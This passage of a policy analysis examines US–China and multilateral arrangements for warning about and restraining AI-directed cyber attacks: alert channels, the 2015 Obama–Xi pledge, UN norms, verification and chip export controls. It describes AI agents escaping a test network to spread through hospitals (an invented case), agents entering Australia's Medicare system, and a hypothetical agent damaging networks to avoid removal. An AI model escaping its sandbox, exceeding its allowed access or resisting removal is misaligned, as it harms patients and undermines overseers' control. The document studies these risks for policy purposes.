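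The nuclear centres have the best record. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create them in 1987, and staff on both sides exchange short messages in a fixed format, day and night, mostly the notices that arms control agreements require. This routine probably keeps the centres working, because the staff know the forms and each other's habits before anything goes wrong. Al-Sayed thinks such a format would also force governments to settle technical and organisational questions about AI. The centres still depend on political will. When Russia suspended the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, it stopped sending the notices that treaty required, but said it would keep announcing missile launches under an older agreement.

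Countries outside the US–China talks already have a modest alternative in the UN's global directory of contact points for cyber incidents. UN members agreed to create it in 2023, and it opened in May 2024. More than 100 states have joined. Each can name a diplomatic contact and a technical one, and the UN sends test messages to see who replies.

There is little public evidence of how the directory would perform in a crisis. Taking part is voluntary, and a contact has no firm duty to answer. Small states may be held back by a lack of staff rather than a lack of equipment or will, since a ministry with three cyber specialists can't have one on duty every night. Only governments can use the directory, so OpenAI could not have used it to find the right person in Canberra. The US government could have, if OpenAI had told it about the Medicare breach.

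### An invented case, hour by hour

Suppose an American developer is testing how well its agents can hack. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday in Beijing, Friday lunchtime in Washington, some of the agents get out of the test network and into a Chinese hospital's network. They leave behind a program that copies itself to other hospitals and disrupts their booking and laboratory systems. The number of affected hospitals doubles every four hours.

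| Hour (Beijing time) | Hospitals | What happens | Where the warning stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Sat, 2 am) | 1 | The agents enter the first hospital | Nobody has noticed |
| 4 (6 am) | 2 | A monitoring tool alerts the developer's staff in California | They assume the activity is part of the test |
| 8 (10 am) | 4 | Hospitals report failures to Chinese regulators, who see traffic from American servers | The regulators have no agreed way to ask whose agents these are |
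| 12 (2 pm) | 8 | The developer recognises its agents and stops them, but the program keeps spreading | Its lawyers want all the facts before anybody calls the government |
| 16 (6 pm) | 16 | The developer telephones Washington, where it is 5 am | The duty officer doesn't know whether hospitals meet the threshold |
| 20 (10 pm) | 32 | US agencies discuss a draft warning | The officials who may send it can't judge the logs, and one agency doesn't want to describe the weakness |
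| 24 (Sun, 2 am) | 64 | The United States sends the warning | The Chinese contact is an economic official, who has to find the right ministry at night |
| 28 (6 am) | 128 | A technical team in Beijing receives it | The team suspects a trick, because the advice is to disconnect hospital systems |
| 32 (10 am) | 256 | The team finds the program where the warning said it would be, and blocks it | – |

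The developer knew enough to help at hour 12. In the following 20 hours the number of hospitals doubled five times, from 8 to 256. Because each four-hour stall doubles the total, removing any one of them would halve the final figure, wherever it came in the sequence. The governments could therefore begin with the cheapest repairs, a night shift and a list of names, before they agree on harder questions such as the threshold. (A real outbreak would slow down as it ran out of vulnerable hospitals, so the later figures are too high.)

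The stall at hour 4 is realistic, since OpenAI's staff made a similar judgement about an alert in June 2026. No alert channel can fix such a stall, because the government doesn't yet know that anything has happened.

If Beijing asked Washington about the attack at hour 8, and Washington passed the attack times and network addresses on to the large developers, the developer whose agents were involved might recognise them at hour 9 or 10 instead of hour 12. It would therefore be a mistake to restrict the channel to warnings about the sender's own models.

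The first notice, at hour 12, needn't explain the cause. BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation* notes that officials using a line like the one Jiang proposes could describe an event as accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. At that point "under investigation" would be accurate, and an officer could say it immediately. The notice, including the program's fingerprint and instructions for blocking it, would fit on one page. If it reached the right team within an hour and the team took three more hours to act, the outbreak would stop at 16 hospitals.

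Speed also matters for peace between the two countries. From hour 8 to hour 24, Chinese officials watch American servers attack their hospitals and hear nothing from Washington. Some of them will argue for retaliation. An automated defence might respond without human approval, and the Americans could mistake its response for an attack.

If a Chinese developer's agents were spreading through American hospitals, the early delays would be much the same. Chinese officials might take longer to make the political decision to send a warning, judging by how they handled calls in earlier crises. The risk of escalation might also be higher. Al-Sayed points out that the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review suggests the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to some non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects. An outage in hospital booking systems would fall far below that level, but agents that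 spread from a hospital into military communications could come much closer.

### Does a warning admit guilt or reveal weakness?

US officials might object to sending any warning because China could publish it as proof that American AI had attacked hospitals, and patients' families could use it in court. Aviation regulators have dealt with a similar fear for decades by waiving some penalties for pilots who report their own mistakes. The two governments could agree that a warning is not an admission of responsibility and that neither will use one as evidence against the other. International law already helps a little, because it doesn't normally treat a private company's actions as those of its government.

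Silence offers a government little protection when the victim can already see American servers in its records, even though no agreement can control what newspapers or angry politicians make of a leaked message. If China traced the agents to a developer a week later and learned that Washington had known, the accident would look like an attack or a cover-up. The argument for warning the victim is weaker when it hasn't noticed anything, as in Australia. A government that stays silent then has a fair chance of not being found out, so it needs another reason to speak, such as wanting to be warned when its own hospitals are at risk.

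Protecting the government that sends a notice shouldn't also shield the developer. Al-Sayed warns that a channel between states can hide the developer's safety failures. The agreement could keep the notice out of court while leaving regulators and victims free to pursue the developer with other evidence. This would remove one reason for lawyers to hesitate at hour 12, though some still would.

Trump's own comments support the worry about weakness. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes what he said about cooperation on AI the day the two governments announced the channel, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He was talking about American technology, which an alert needn't contain. An alert does reveal that a developer lost control of its agents and roughly what they could do, but the victim has usually seen that already.

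The receiver may have more to hide than the sender, because an honest reply would reveal which hospitals had failed and how long they took to recover, which would be useful to a military planner. The receiver could limit its reply to whether the program was still spreading and whether the blocking instructions had worked.

A government could also abuse the channel by passing off a discovered spying operation as an accident. The receiver can't be sure of the sender's intent, but it can check whether the message helps to end the intrusion. A real warning about an accident should include every known way in and every program left behind. To tell the same story convincingly, a spy agency would have to give up its access. It might give up only the part that the victim had already found, so the receiver should keep searching after it gets the warning.

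## Promises of restraint and mutual help

An alert channel commits a government only to passing on news, but talks could also produce promises about how states act. A state could promise to give up a certain kind of attack (restraint), not to let others attack from its soil (territory), or to assist a state under attack (help). The United States and China made versions of all three promises in September 2015, so there is a record to judge them by.

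### The agreement of September 2015

For years American officials had accused Chinese military hackers of stealing trade secrets from US companies to benefit Chinese competitors. On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced an agreement on such theft during Xi's state visit. In the White House's published text, both governments promise not to "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" with the aim of giving companies a competitive advantage. Intellectual property here includes trade secrets and other confidential business information.

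In the less well-known parts of the agreement, each side promised to respond promptly when the other asked for information or help with malicious cyber activity. Each also agreed to investigate cybercrimes, collect electronic evidence and curb malicious activity coming from its territory, as far as its own laws allowed. Ministers would meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side had responded, and a hotline would handle requests that stalled. The two governments set up no way to check whether either side kept its promise not to steal.

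The pledge did not cover ordinary spying. According to Brookings' *To hack or not to hack*, Obama told reporters that the US government did not engage in economic cyber espionage for commercial gain, so by his account the pledge required no change in US conduct. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) affirms a related principle, not limited to hacking, that neither states nor companies should use illegal methods to gain commercial advantages.

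Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* describes two rounds of talks, in December 2015 and June 2016, which produced some joint exercises and guidelines for requesting help. China's police ministry reported in August 2016 that the hotline was running. The Washington Post reported that China had arrested several hackers before the summit, but neither government confirmed it, according to CFR's *Top Five Cyber Policy Developments 2015*.

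### Counting the break-ins

Most of the evidence about the agreement's effect comes from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye. It covers activity since early 2013 by 72 groups that FireEye believed were based in China or worked for Chinese state interests. FireEye found 262 break-ins, 182 of them in the United States. Break-ins began to decline in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. They dropped further just before Xi's visit, and FireEye thought China might have arranged this drop to avoid embarrassment.

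FireEye published the monthly figures only as a graph, and other accounts cite different points from it. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016) reports a peak of just over 70 in September 2013 and a fall to 10 by the start of September 2015. Segal starts from 60 in February 2013.

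These can't all be new break-ins, because those three busy months alone would account for about 200 of the 262. The graph's title refers to "active" compromises, so FireEye presumably counted a long intrusion once for every month it lasted. The curve could then fall because victims removed intruders sooner, even if the hackers broke in just as often. The data also come mainly from FireEye's own customers and investigations. Still, counting methods alone can't easily explain a fall this large, and the heads of the NSA and the CIA said in 2016 that they too were seeing fewer attacks from China.

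Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 of the groups still broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. One group collected files on navigation software at an American technology company, probably to steal them. Such software has both military and commercial uses, so FireEye could not tell from the intrusion alone whether it was the kind of spying that the two presidents had ruled out.

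### Why the numbers fell

Some American officials credited their government's pressure for the decline in break-ins. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with hacking companies, the first such charges against another government's personnel. Obama created a legal basis for sanctions in April 2015 and, shortly before Xi arrived, threatened to use it. The timing of the charges closely matches the start of the decline, but American pressure doesn't easily explain why break-ins also fell in other countries.

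James Lewis of CSIS, a Washington think tank, thought that Xi was mainly trying to modernise the army and reduce corruption. Some hackers may have been selling secrets on the side. According to the American charges, a Chinese state company had hired the officers' unit to build a secret database of corporate intelligence. A leader who wanted to stop his soldiers doing private business would have ended such work with or without Obama. Lawfare suggested that the American accusations may have helped Xi by giving him information about what his own hackers were doing.

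The hackers may also have become harder to catch. Greg Austin of the EastWest Institute argued that they had moved from collecting everything to choosing their targets. Others may have switched to targets in other countries. Segal cites a finding by the Russian security firm Kaspersky that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016.

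Army reform and American pressure together probably explain most of the decline, which is close to FireEye's own conclusion. The agreement can't have started the decline. FireEye executive Daniel McWhorter thought China could accept the agreement because it had already changed direction. But the agreement may have helped keep the numbers down afterwards, and it gave American officials something specific to complain about at each meeting.

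### The accusations of 2018

In the summer of 2018, Lewis said that most people still thought the agreement was holding (Mitchell 2018, *CSIS' Lewis*). An article that CNAS (2018) published that April had found little evidence of obvious violations, partly because the terms were so ambiguous. *Careful what you wish for*, in The Strategist, describes how hackers linked to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency, stayed active and were more careful than earlier groups, while the army's hackers apparently turned to preparing for war.

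In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, with working for a hacking group associated with China's Ministry of State Security. The group allegedly broke into companies that manage other firms' computer systems, and through them reached clients in at least a dozen countries. In *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, Rosenstein said that the hacking violated China's 2015 commitment. He noted that many of the victims worked in industries that China's "Made in China 2025" plan had singled out for growth.

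That overlap is suggestive, but it doesn't show that a Chinese company received the stolen files, and no court has tested the charges. The range of victims could also partly reflect which firms happened to use the hacked service companies. Even so, the victims included packaging and mining firms, whose secrets have little obvious military value. China probably broke the promise, but proving it would require evidence of what happened to the data inside China.

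### "What they do, we do too"

In May 2026, Trump made the distinction between kinds of spying harder to defend. After the Beijing summit, he told reporters about his exchange with Xi on cyber attacks and added, "You know, what they do, we do too," according to CSIS.

CSIS calls Trump's remark to reporters a notable concession for a sitting president because he seemed to treat the two countries' operations as equivalent. US intelligence agencies describe China as the most active and persistent cyber threat to the United States. American officials worry particularly about Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state campaign that has gained access to US energy, water and communications networks but has not yet caused outages. Trump was admitting to preparations for sabotage if he meant that the United States does the same in China, and contradicting Obama if he meant the theft of trade secrets. He most likely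 meant spying in general, and he was speaking offhand, not setting policy.

The remark suggests that neither leader expects the other to give up espionage, and a general promise not to hack each other would not be credible. Narrower promises might be easier to discuss now, since American negotiators no longer have to pretend that only one side has something to give up. One such promise could cover access to the networks of hospitals and power companies. A human spy can find a way into a power company's network and leave it unused for years. An AI agent told to keep that access might damage something while trying to avoid removal, and start a crisis that its own government didn't want. Both governments therefore have a selfish reason to promise not to leave agents unattended in such networks.

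### The UN norms on territory and help

In July 2015, two months before the Obama–Xi agreement, a group of government experts that included Americans, Chinese and Russians agreed on 11 norms for states' behaviour in cyberspace. The report published by the United Nations (2015) describes them as voluntary and non-binding. Three of them bear on territory and help:

- States should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts, meaning acts that break a state's obligations under international law.
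- They should consider how best to exchange information, assist each other and prosecute criminal and terrorist use of computer networks.
- They should respond to appropriate requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack, and to requests to reduce attacks on such infrastructure that come from their own territory.

The norm on territory derives from an older legal principle called due diligence, as UNIDIR's *Due Diligence in Cyberspace* (2023) explains. Governments disagree about whether that principle already binds them in cyberspace, which is one reason the experts chose a voluntary norm.

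A later group explained the norms in a 2021 report published by the United Nations. According to the group, a state that knows about an attack from its territory, or is notified of one in good faith, should take reasonable and feasible steps to end it. The state need not guarantee a result or monitor everything on its networks. The victim should notify the state, which should acknowledge the notice, but acknowledging it doesn't mean agreeing with it. A state that lacks the skills to act can ask other states or companies for help, and whoever helps must not use the opportunity to attack that state.

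These terms are sensible, but a reluctant government can still say that it didn't know, that it lacked the means or that the request was not appropriate. American experience with Russia shows how such excuses work in practice.

### Russia and the ransomware gangs

In May 2021 a Russian-speaking gang called DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the fuel used on the US east coast, and the company shut its pipeline for several days. A few weeks later another gang, REvil, attacked the meat producer JBS. American officials accused the Russian government of tolerating the criminals, but not of ordering either attack. A government's promise not to let its territory be used for cyber attacks is meant to prevent such tolerance.

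Joe Biden gave Vladimir Putin a list of 16 sectors that he said should be off limits to cyber attack when they met in Geneva on 16 June. The two presidents agreed that experts from both countries would discuss specific cases. In early July REvil attacked customers of the software company Kaseya, affecting up to 1,500 businesses. Biden telephoned Putin and told him that the United States expected Russia to act once it had enough information to identify the attackers.

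Six months passed with little visible result. On 14 January 2022 Russia's security service, the FSB, announced that it had searched 25 addresses, detained 14 members of REvil and seized cash, cryptocurrency and 20 expensive cars. It said it had acted at the request of the United States. A US official said one of those detained was responsible for the attack on Colonial Pipeline.

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February, and in April a Russian official said Washington had closed the channel. The prosecutions continued in a reduced form, and Russian courts convicted eight of the men in 2024 and 2025, mainly of offences involving stolen payment cards and malware, not of extorting American companies. Four of them were released after sentencing because they had already spent long enough in detention.

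The arrests show that Russia could find such criminals when its leaders wanted to. They are weaker evidence that the talks worked. The FSB made the arrests when Russia had troops massed near Ukraine and wanted concessions from the United States, and a foreign operation had already forced REvil offline in October 2021. The arrests may have been a gesture that did Russia little harm. Still, the Americans got more by naming people and supplying evidence than they had by complaining about ransomware in general.

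An exchange between Washington and Beijing could end the same way in a crisis over Taiwan. It would be more useful if each completed case produced a lasting result, such as an arrest or a repaired system, that did not depend on the next meeting taking place.

### An attack that involves four countries

Suppose a criminal in Brazil uses an AI agent to attack a hospital in the United States. The agent uses a Chinese developer's model, and its software runs on rented servers in the Netherlands. No government ordered the attack, so none has broken a promise of restraint. The other two promises affect each country differently.

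| Country | Link to the attack | Does a territory promise apply? | Most useful help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | The criminal lives there | Yes, once the authorities know | Arrest him, which may take months |
| China | The developer is based there | Yes, if the model runs on the developer's servers in China; no, if the criminal downloaded it | Get the developer to close the account, which takes minutes |
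| Netherlands | The agent runs on servers there | Yes, once the authorities know | Have the servers shut down within hours and their contents saved |
| United States | The hospital is there | No | Send the other three the times and network addresses |

China's position depends on how the criminal runs the model. If he uses the developer's online service, the agent's decisions come from machines in China, and a good-faith notice should lead Beijing to act. If he downloaded the model, the attack has no physical connection with China. A promise that made governments responsible for every copy of a model developed in their countries would be very hard to keep, including for the United States, whose developers also release models for download.

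Police forces usually exchange evidence through formal legal requests, which can take months, while AI agents can rob a victim in hours. The hospital needs the account closed and the servers shut down on the first day, but can wait to learn the criminal's name. A promise of help could therefore set a deadline of a few hours for stopping an attack and leave the slower legal procedure for identifying and prosecuting the attacker. The Dutch authorities would need to save the servers' contents before shutting them down, or the evidence against the attacker might disappear.

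The UN norms are harder to apply when nobody intended the attack. The norm on the use of a state's territory covers "internationally wrongful acts", and the norm on requests for help covers "malicious" activity. No human wished Australia harm when OpenAI's agents entered its Medicare system, so a government could argue that neither norm applied. A new promise could avoid this argument by covering any unauthorised entry by an AI system, whether or not anyone intended it.

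The word "knowingly" also weakens the territory promise, because a government that doesn't require its developers to report accidents can truthfully say it didn't know about them. The promise would do little about runaway agents unless it also committed governments to require these reports.

Restraint is easiest to define by target, because victims know what was attacked. They can't observe whether a human was in charge of the intrusion. The 2015 pledge depended on what the thief meant to do with the files, which is just as hard to observe. The UN norms already rule out intentional damage to critical infrastructure when it would break a state's legal obligations, and the 2021 report lists health care, energy, water and finance among the examples. The United States and China could repeat that commitment and state that it also applies to operations by AI agents. They could then add a promise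 to keep a human in charge of every intrusion, because the existing norm doesn't cover intrusions that cause no damage.

### What wider groups can do

A promise between two governments doesn't bind other countries, but they can choose to adopt it. In November 2015, G20 leaders meeting in Antalya, Turkey, accepted the pledge against commercial cyber theft in almost the same words. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) argues that this would probably not have happened without the earlier understanding between Obama and Xi, and that the larger membership gave the pledge more legitimacy. China also made similar agreements with Britain in 2015 and Australia in 2017. A promise about AI agents and hospitals could spread the same way.

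The forums that might take it up have very different members and powers.

| Forum | Members | Powers | Work on AI and cyber attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN permanent mechanism on cyber security | All 193 UN members | Makes recommendations by consensus | Takes over discussion of the 2015 norms from 2026 |
| UN cybercrime convention | 72 states signed in October 2025, including China and Russia but not the United States | Binds states that ratify it, once 40 have done so | Covers hacking in general, with no separate offence for AI |
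| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN members | Discussion only | First session in July 2026, with a report by a scientific panel |
| Allied cyber agencies | The United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan and others | Publish technical warnings and advice | Joint warning in April 2026 about Chinese covert networks |
| G7 | Seven rich democracies and the EU | Political commitments, which members can back with joint sanctions | Discussed sharing information about AI incidents in June 2026 |
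| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union, including the United States, China and Russia | Political commitments | Adopted the pledge on commercial theft in 2015 |

UN members agreed in July 2025 to create the permanent mechanism, after more than two decades of temporary groups. Because it doesn't expire, a small state can raise a problem every year without first winning a vote to create a new forum. But any member can block a decision, so the mechanism is better suited to explaining existing norms, for example by stating that they apply to AI agents, than to judging whether China or the United States has broken one.

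The cybercrime convention is the only one of these arrangements that would create legal duties. Governments that ratify it must make hacking a crime, name a contact who is available day and night, and help each other preserve and collect electronic evidence. If the United States joined, the convention could give American prosecutors in the invented case faster access to the servers' contents. Human rights groups object that governments could use it to demand evidence about any crime that carries a sentence of at least four years, and some countries punish criticism of the government that severely. A state may refuse a request that it believes is aimed at somebody's political opinions, but it doesn't have to. The convention would do little about runaway agents, because its hacking offences require intent.

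The UN's AI dialogue includes countries that have no frontier developers but could easily be victims of AI-directed attacks. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes its first session, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Governments' first priority was help with building their own AI capacity, while most other participants put safety first. The United States sent a working-level delegation, whose speaker emphasised economic growth and the adoption of AI. A panel of 40 scientists reported that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lagged behind. The panel's chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations. The dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, so it is unlikely to host anything permanent.

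The allied agencies can't make rules for China, but they can give defenders technical information. Their April warning described how Chinese hackers had moved from servers they obtained themselves to large hidden networks of hacked household devices. These networks also complicate any promise by a government to stop attacks from its own territory, because an attack appears to come from thousands of homes in many countries, and each government can clean up only the devices on its own soil. Joint warnings give all these governments the same technical description at once. China is unlikely to accept the agencies' conclusions about who is responsible, since all the agencies belong to the United States or its partners.

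At their June summit in Évian, France, the G7 leaders had lunch with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies and discussed sharing information about incidents. However, Tanner and colleagues report that the leaders' summit texts did not mention the G7's own reporting framework for AI developers, which ministers had updated in May. The G7 could still be useful if China broke a promise, because sanctions by seven large economies would hurt more than American sanctions alone.

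China is building its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries agreed in July to establish. If it and the American-led groups write separate rules for AI incidents, a Brazilian official making an urgent request to another country may have to work out which rules that country follows.

### How would anyone know?

A promise to limit hacking is harder to verify than a limit on missiles, because nobody can count intrusions that victims haven't noticed. The Cipher Brief's *The U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* calls it virtually impossible to know the true number. Suppose Chinese hackers break into 100 companies in one year and the victims notice half of the intrusions. The next year the hackers break into 50 companies but are more careful, and the victims notice only one in ten. Known cases fall from 50 to 5, or by 90 per cent, although the real number has fallen by only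 half. A curve like FireEye's could therefore exaggerate how well a promise of restraint is working. Better detection could also make an honest government look as if it were cheating.

Much of the checking will fall to intelligence agencies, which have the best chance of learning who ordered an operation. A promise to stop all cyber espionage would also make little sense because each side would give up one of its main ways of finding out whether the other had kept the promise. But if the agencies kept their evidence secret, China could dismiss an American accusation as an invention, and other countries would have to decide whom to believe.

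Developers' records could help in a narrower set of cases. Each day, a developer could compute a fingerprint of its logs, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single character, and give it to an outside body without revealing the conversations. If China later accused the United States of disguising a spying operation as a runaway test, the developer could show the relevant logs to an auditor whom both governments accepted. The auditor would compute the fingerprint again and compare it with the original to check that nobody had changed the logs since the day of the attack. A match would not prove that the logs were complete or that the original instructions were honest, and the method would not help with a model that a spy agency runs on its own computers.

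The promises about territory and help are much easier to check, because the state that makes a request can see how the other responds. If Washington sends Beijing 40 requests in a year, it can count how many Beijing acknowledged, how long each reply took and how often the attacks stopped. A few of the requests could concern cases in which Washington already knows the answer. A government might still act against unimportant criminals and protect useful ones, so the two sides should compare the serious cases separately. The ministers' meetings planned in 2015 were meant to do roughly this, and officials could revive the idea without negotiating anything new.

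Finding a violation doesn't ensure that the violator is punished. In December 2025 the White House dropped plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security for a huge hacking campaign, reportedly to protect a trade truce, according to Just Security's *America's Cyber Retreat Is Undermining Indo-Pacific Security* (2025). CSIS identifies the campaign as Salt Typhoon's break-in to American telephone networks. The 2015 agreement allowed that kind of espionage, so the campaign broke no promise between the two countries. But Beijing could reasonably conclude that Washington would also overlook a broken promise when trade was at stake. A promise of help depends less on sanctions, because a government that ignores the other side's requests can expect its own to be ignored when its hospitals are under attack.

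## Competition over chips as an obstacle

In May 2026 Aalok Mehta of CSIS said that almost no US policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw AI as a race with a single winner. The Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* quoted him just before Trump's trip to Beijing. The two governments have since agreed to talk, but the reasoning he described still supports the common argument that states competing over AI chips can't cooperate on AI-directed attacks.

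The argument that competition over chips is an obstacle to talks has four premises. First, access to advanced chips determines who can train and run the strongest models, so each government counts its rival's gain as its own loss. Second, one side will use talks about attacks to bargain over chips. Third, the tools used to catch attackers are also used to enforce export controls, so technical cooperation would help Washington police its chip rules. Fourth, neither government trusts the other enough to send it anything useful.

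### The chip rules in December 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In December 2025 Trump made an exception for Nvidia's H200. The chip is two generations behind Nvidia's best, but it is the most advanced Nvidia chip Chinese companies can buy, and they need an American licence for it. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that have applied since January. Among other things, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and a maker can ship no more than half as many to China as it ships to American customers.

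In practice, China's government has restricted these sales more than Washington has. Washington approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to licensing data in Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*. Yet about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong this autumn for permission to enter mainland China, where officials want companies to use domestic chips. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the three months to 25 October. On 17 November it announced it had stopped shipping them, and The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that the company gave no reason.

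Until November, a company in Shenzhen that wasn't allowed to buy Nvidia's newest chips could rent them from a data centre in Malaysia to train a model. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, wrote in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem* that such rentals supply about a fifth of Chinese technology companies' AI computing power and could supply a third next year. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* thinks the share is already about 30 per cent.

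Under the Commerce Department's rule of 16 November, suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H200-class chips. Shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil generally need a licence too, and data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain one. Chinese companies may still rent chips inside the United States.

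WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule surprised many lawyers, because the department had previously advised that export controls did not cover renting out computing power. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the department now maintains that supplying chips for such rentals to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. Two days after the announcement, Tencent warned that a future AI model could take longer to build.

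### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

A simple model with invented numbers can test the first premise. Suppose the United States and China each send the other one warning a month. The receiver gains 10 from a warning (b), and the sender loses 2 (c) in staff time and revealed methods. Each government subtracts a fraction r of its rival's gain from its own result. At r = 0 it doesn't care how the rival does, and at r = 1 a gain of 1 for the rival is as bad as a loss of 1 at home. If either government ever takes a warning without sending one, the exchange ends for good.

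While both share, each gains 8 a month and sees its rival gain 8, so it values the month at 8(1 − r). A government that cheats gains 10 that month and enjoys seeing its rival lose 2, so it values the month at 10 + 2r. It gets nothing afterwards. The choice therefore depends on the weight each government puts on the future, meaning how much next month counts compared with this one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Sharing lasts only if that weight is at least

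1 − (1 − r)(b − c) ÷ (b + rc)

The middle column of the table shows the results. The last column shows the results with one assumption changed: a warning also benefits its sender by 6, for instance because the receiver arrests a gang that robs hospitals in both countries.

| Concern about the rival's gain (r) | Weight on the future needed | Weight needed if the warning also helps its sender |
|---|---|---|
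| 0 | 0.20 | None |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.78 |

Rivalry makes sharing harder, but rules it out only when r reaches 1. In the last column, a government with r below 0.4 would send the warning even if it expected nothing back. A government that minds its rival's gain much more will share only if it gives enough weight to future exchanges. That weight includes the chance that the exchange survives until next month, so if officials see a one-in-five chance that a quarrel will end it before then, the weight can't exceed 0.8. Sharing that helps only the receiver then fails once r passes about 0.7.

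The model is too optimistic in assuming that each side can see whether the other has shared, since cheating that nobody notices goes unpunished.

Political scientists have debated this problem for decades. Robert Powell argued in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) that a rival's gain matters when the rival could use it to attack, but much less when war would be too damaging to be worth fighting. Duncan Snidal showed in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that the concern is greatest between two states and weakens quickly as more states take part. Snidal's finding suggests that talks between Washington and Beijing alone would be harder, and it is a reason to send warnings about criminals to many countries at once.

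Powell's point is a stronger objection to the first premise, because it implies that r varies by item. A thousand advanced chips could train a model for the Chinese armed forces, so American officials have reason to put r near 1 for chips. A warning that keeps a hospital in Chengdu open gives those forces almost nothing, and the same is true in reverse of a Chinese warning that protects a hospital in Ohio. A report of an unpatched flaw is much more like the chips, since the receiver could use it to break into the sender's own networks. The premise is true of chips and some cyber secrets, but the argument includes no reason to think it is also true of ordinary warnings.

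Some officials may apply one high r to everything, because they don't separate the items or because voters would punish them for helping China at all. This political obstacle could be as effective as a strategic one.

### Will one side tie the talks to chips?

The evidence for the second premise comes mainly from Geneva, where the two governments held their first official talks on AI risk in May 2024. According to The Times, which spoke to four people who attended, a large American delegation arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese side dismissed its worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. Former Biden administration officials cited in The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) said the Chinese officials made the unwinding of US controls a condition for progress on AI safety.

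Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told The Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". They had some reason for suspicion in 2024, because the United States had tightened its chip rules seven months earlier and China's AI developers were further behind then. A safety rule based on the most advanced models might have looked like a second way to hold them back. However, the named witnesses are American, and a Chinese participant might have said that chips were a fair subject for a meeting about AI.

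The chip controls did not prevent every agreement. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed in Peru that humans would keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, although Washington had not lifted the controls. The promise was narrow and required neither side to give up anything it wanted to keep. People in the AI industry now advise the Trump administration to seek similar deals on specific risks, according to The Times.

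By 2026 the Chinese side was willing to proceed without chips on the agenda. CSIS reported that Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said the leaders had not discussed chip controls in Beijing in May. Before Xi's visit in September, people familiar with the preparations told Nikkei that Beijing hoped to reopen the subject, according to TNW. The American negotiators refused. Stanciuc reports that Greer said they had excluded controls on chips and chipmaking equipment from the New York talks. China still accepted the dialogue and the alert channel a few days later.

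Kyle Chan of Brookings told the South China Morning Post that this silence was "especially strange" because Xi had regularly raised the controls with Biden. He thinks Chinese leaders have become more confident that their country can make its own chips. The market research firm TrendForce expects foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market to fall from 34 per cent last year to 21 per cent in 2026. That forecast somewhat exaggerates China's progress because Beijing has kept H200s out, and it doesn't measure the quality of Chinese chips. Paul Triolo, the consultant on Chinese technology, suggests that the two governments may have discussed chips but left the subject out of their statements because neither could admit at home to a concession.

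Chinese officials also seem to take the danger more seriously than in 2024. In September, China's cyberspace regulator warned of "extreme AI loss of control risks", a subject that Chinese diplomats in Geneva had reportedly called academic. Sullivan thinks Beijing now sees the issue as more urgent. If he is right, Chinese officials no longer need concessions on chips to attend a meeting about runaway agents.

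The 16 November rule tested this more severely. The next day, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures but also asked Washington to settle the matter through talks, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* found no mention of chips in Trump's opening remarks or in the Chinese summary of the meeting. That summary promised more cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Bessent announced the understanding on military decisions on 20 November.

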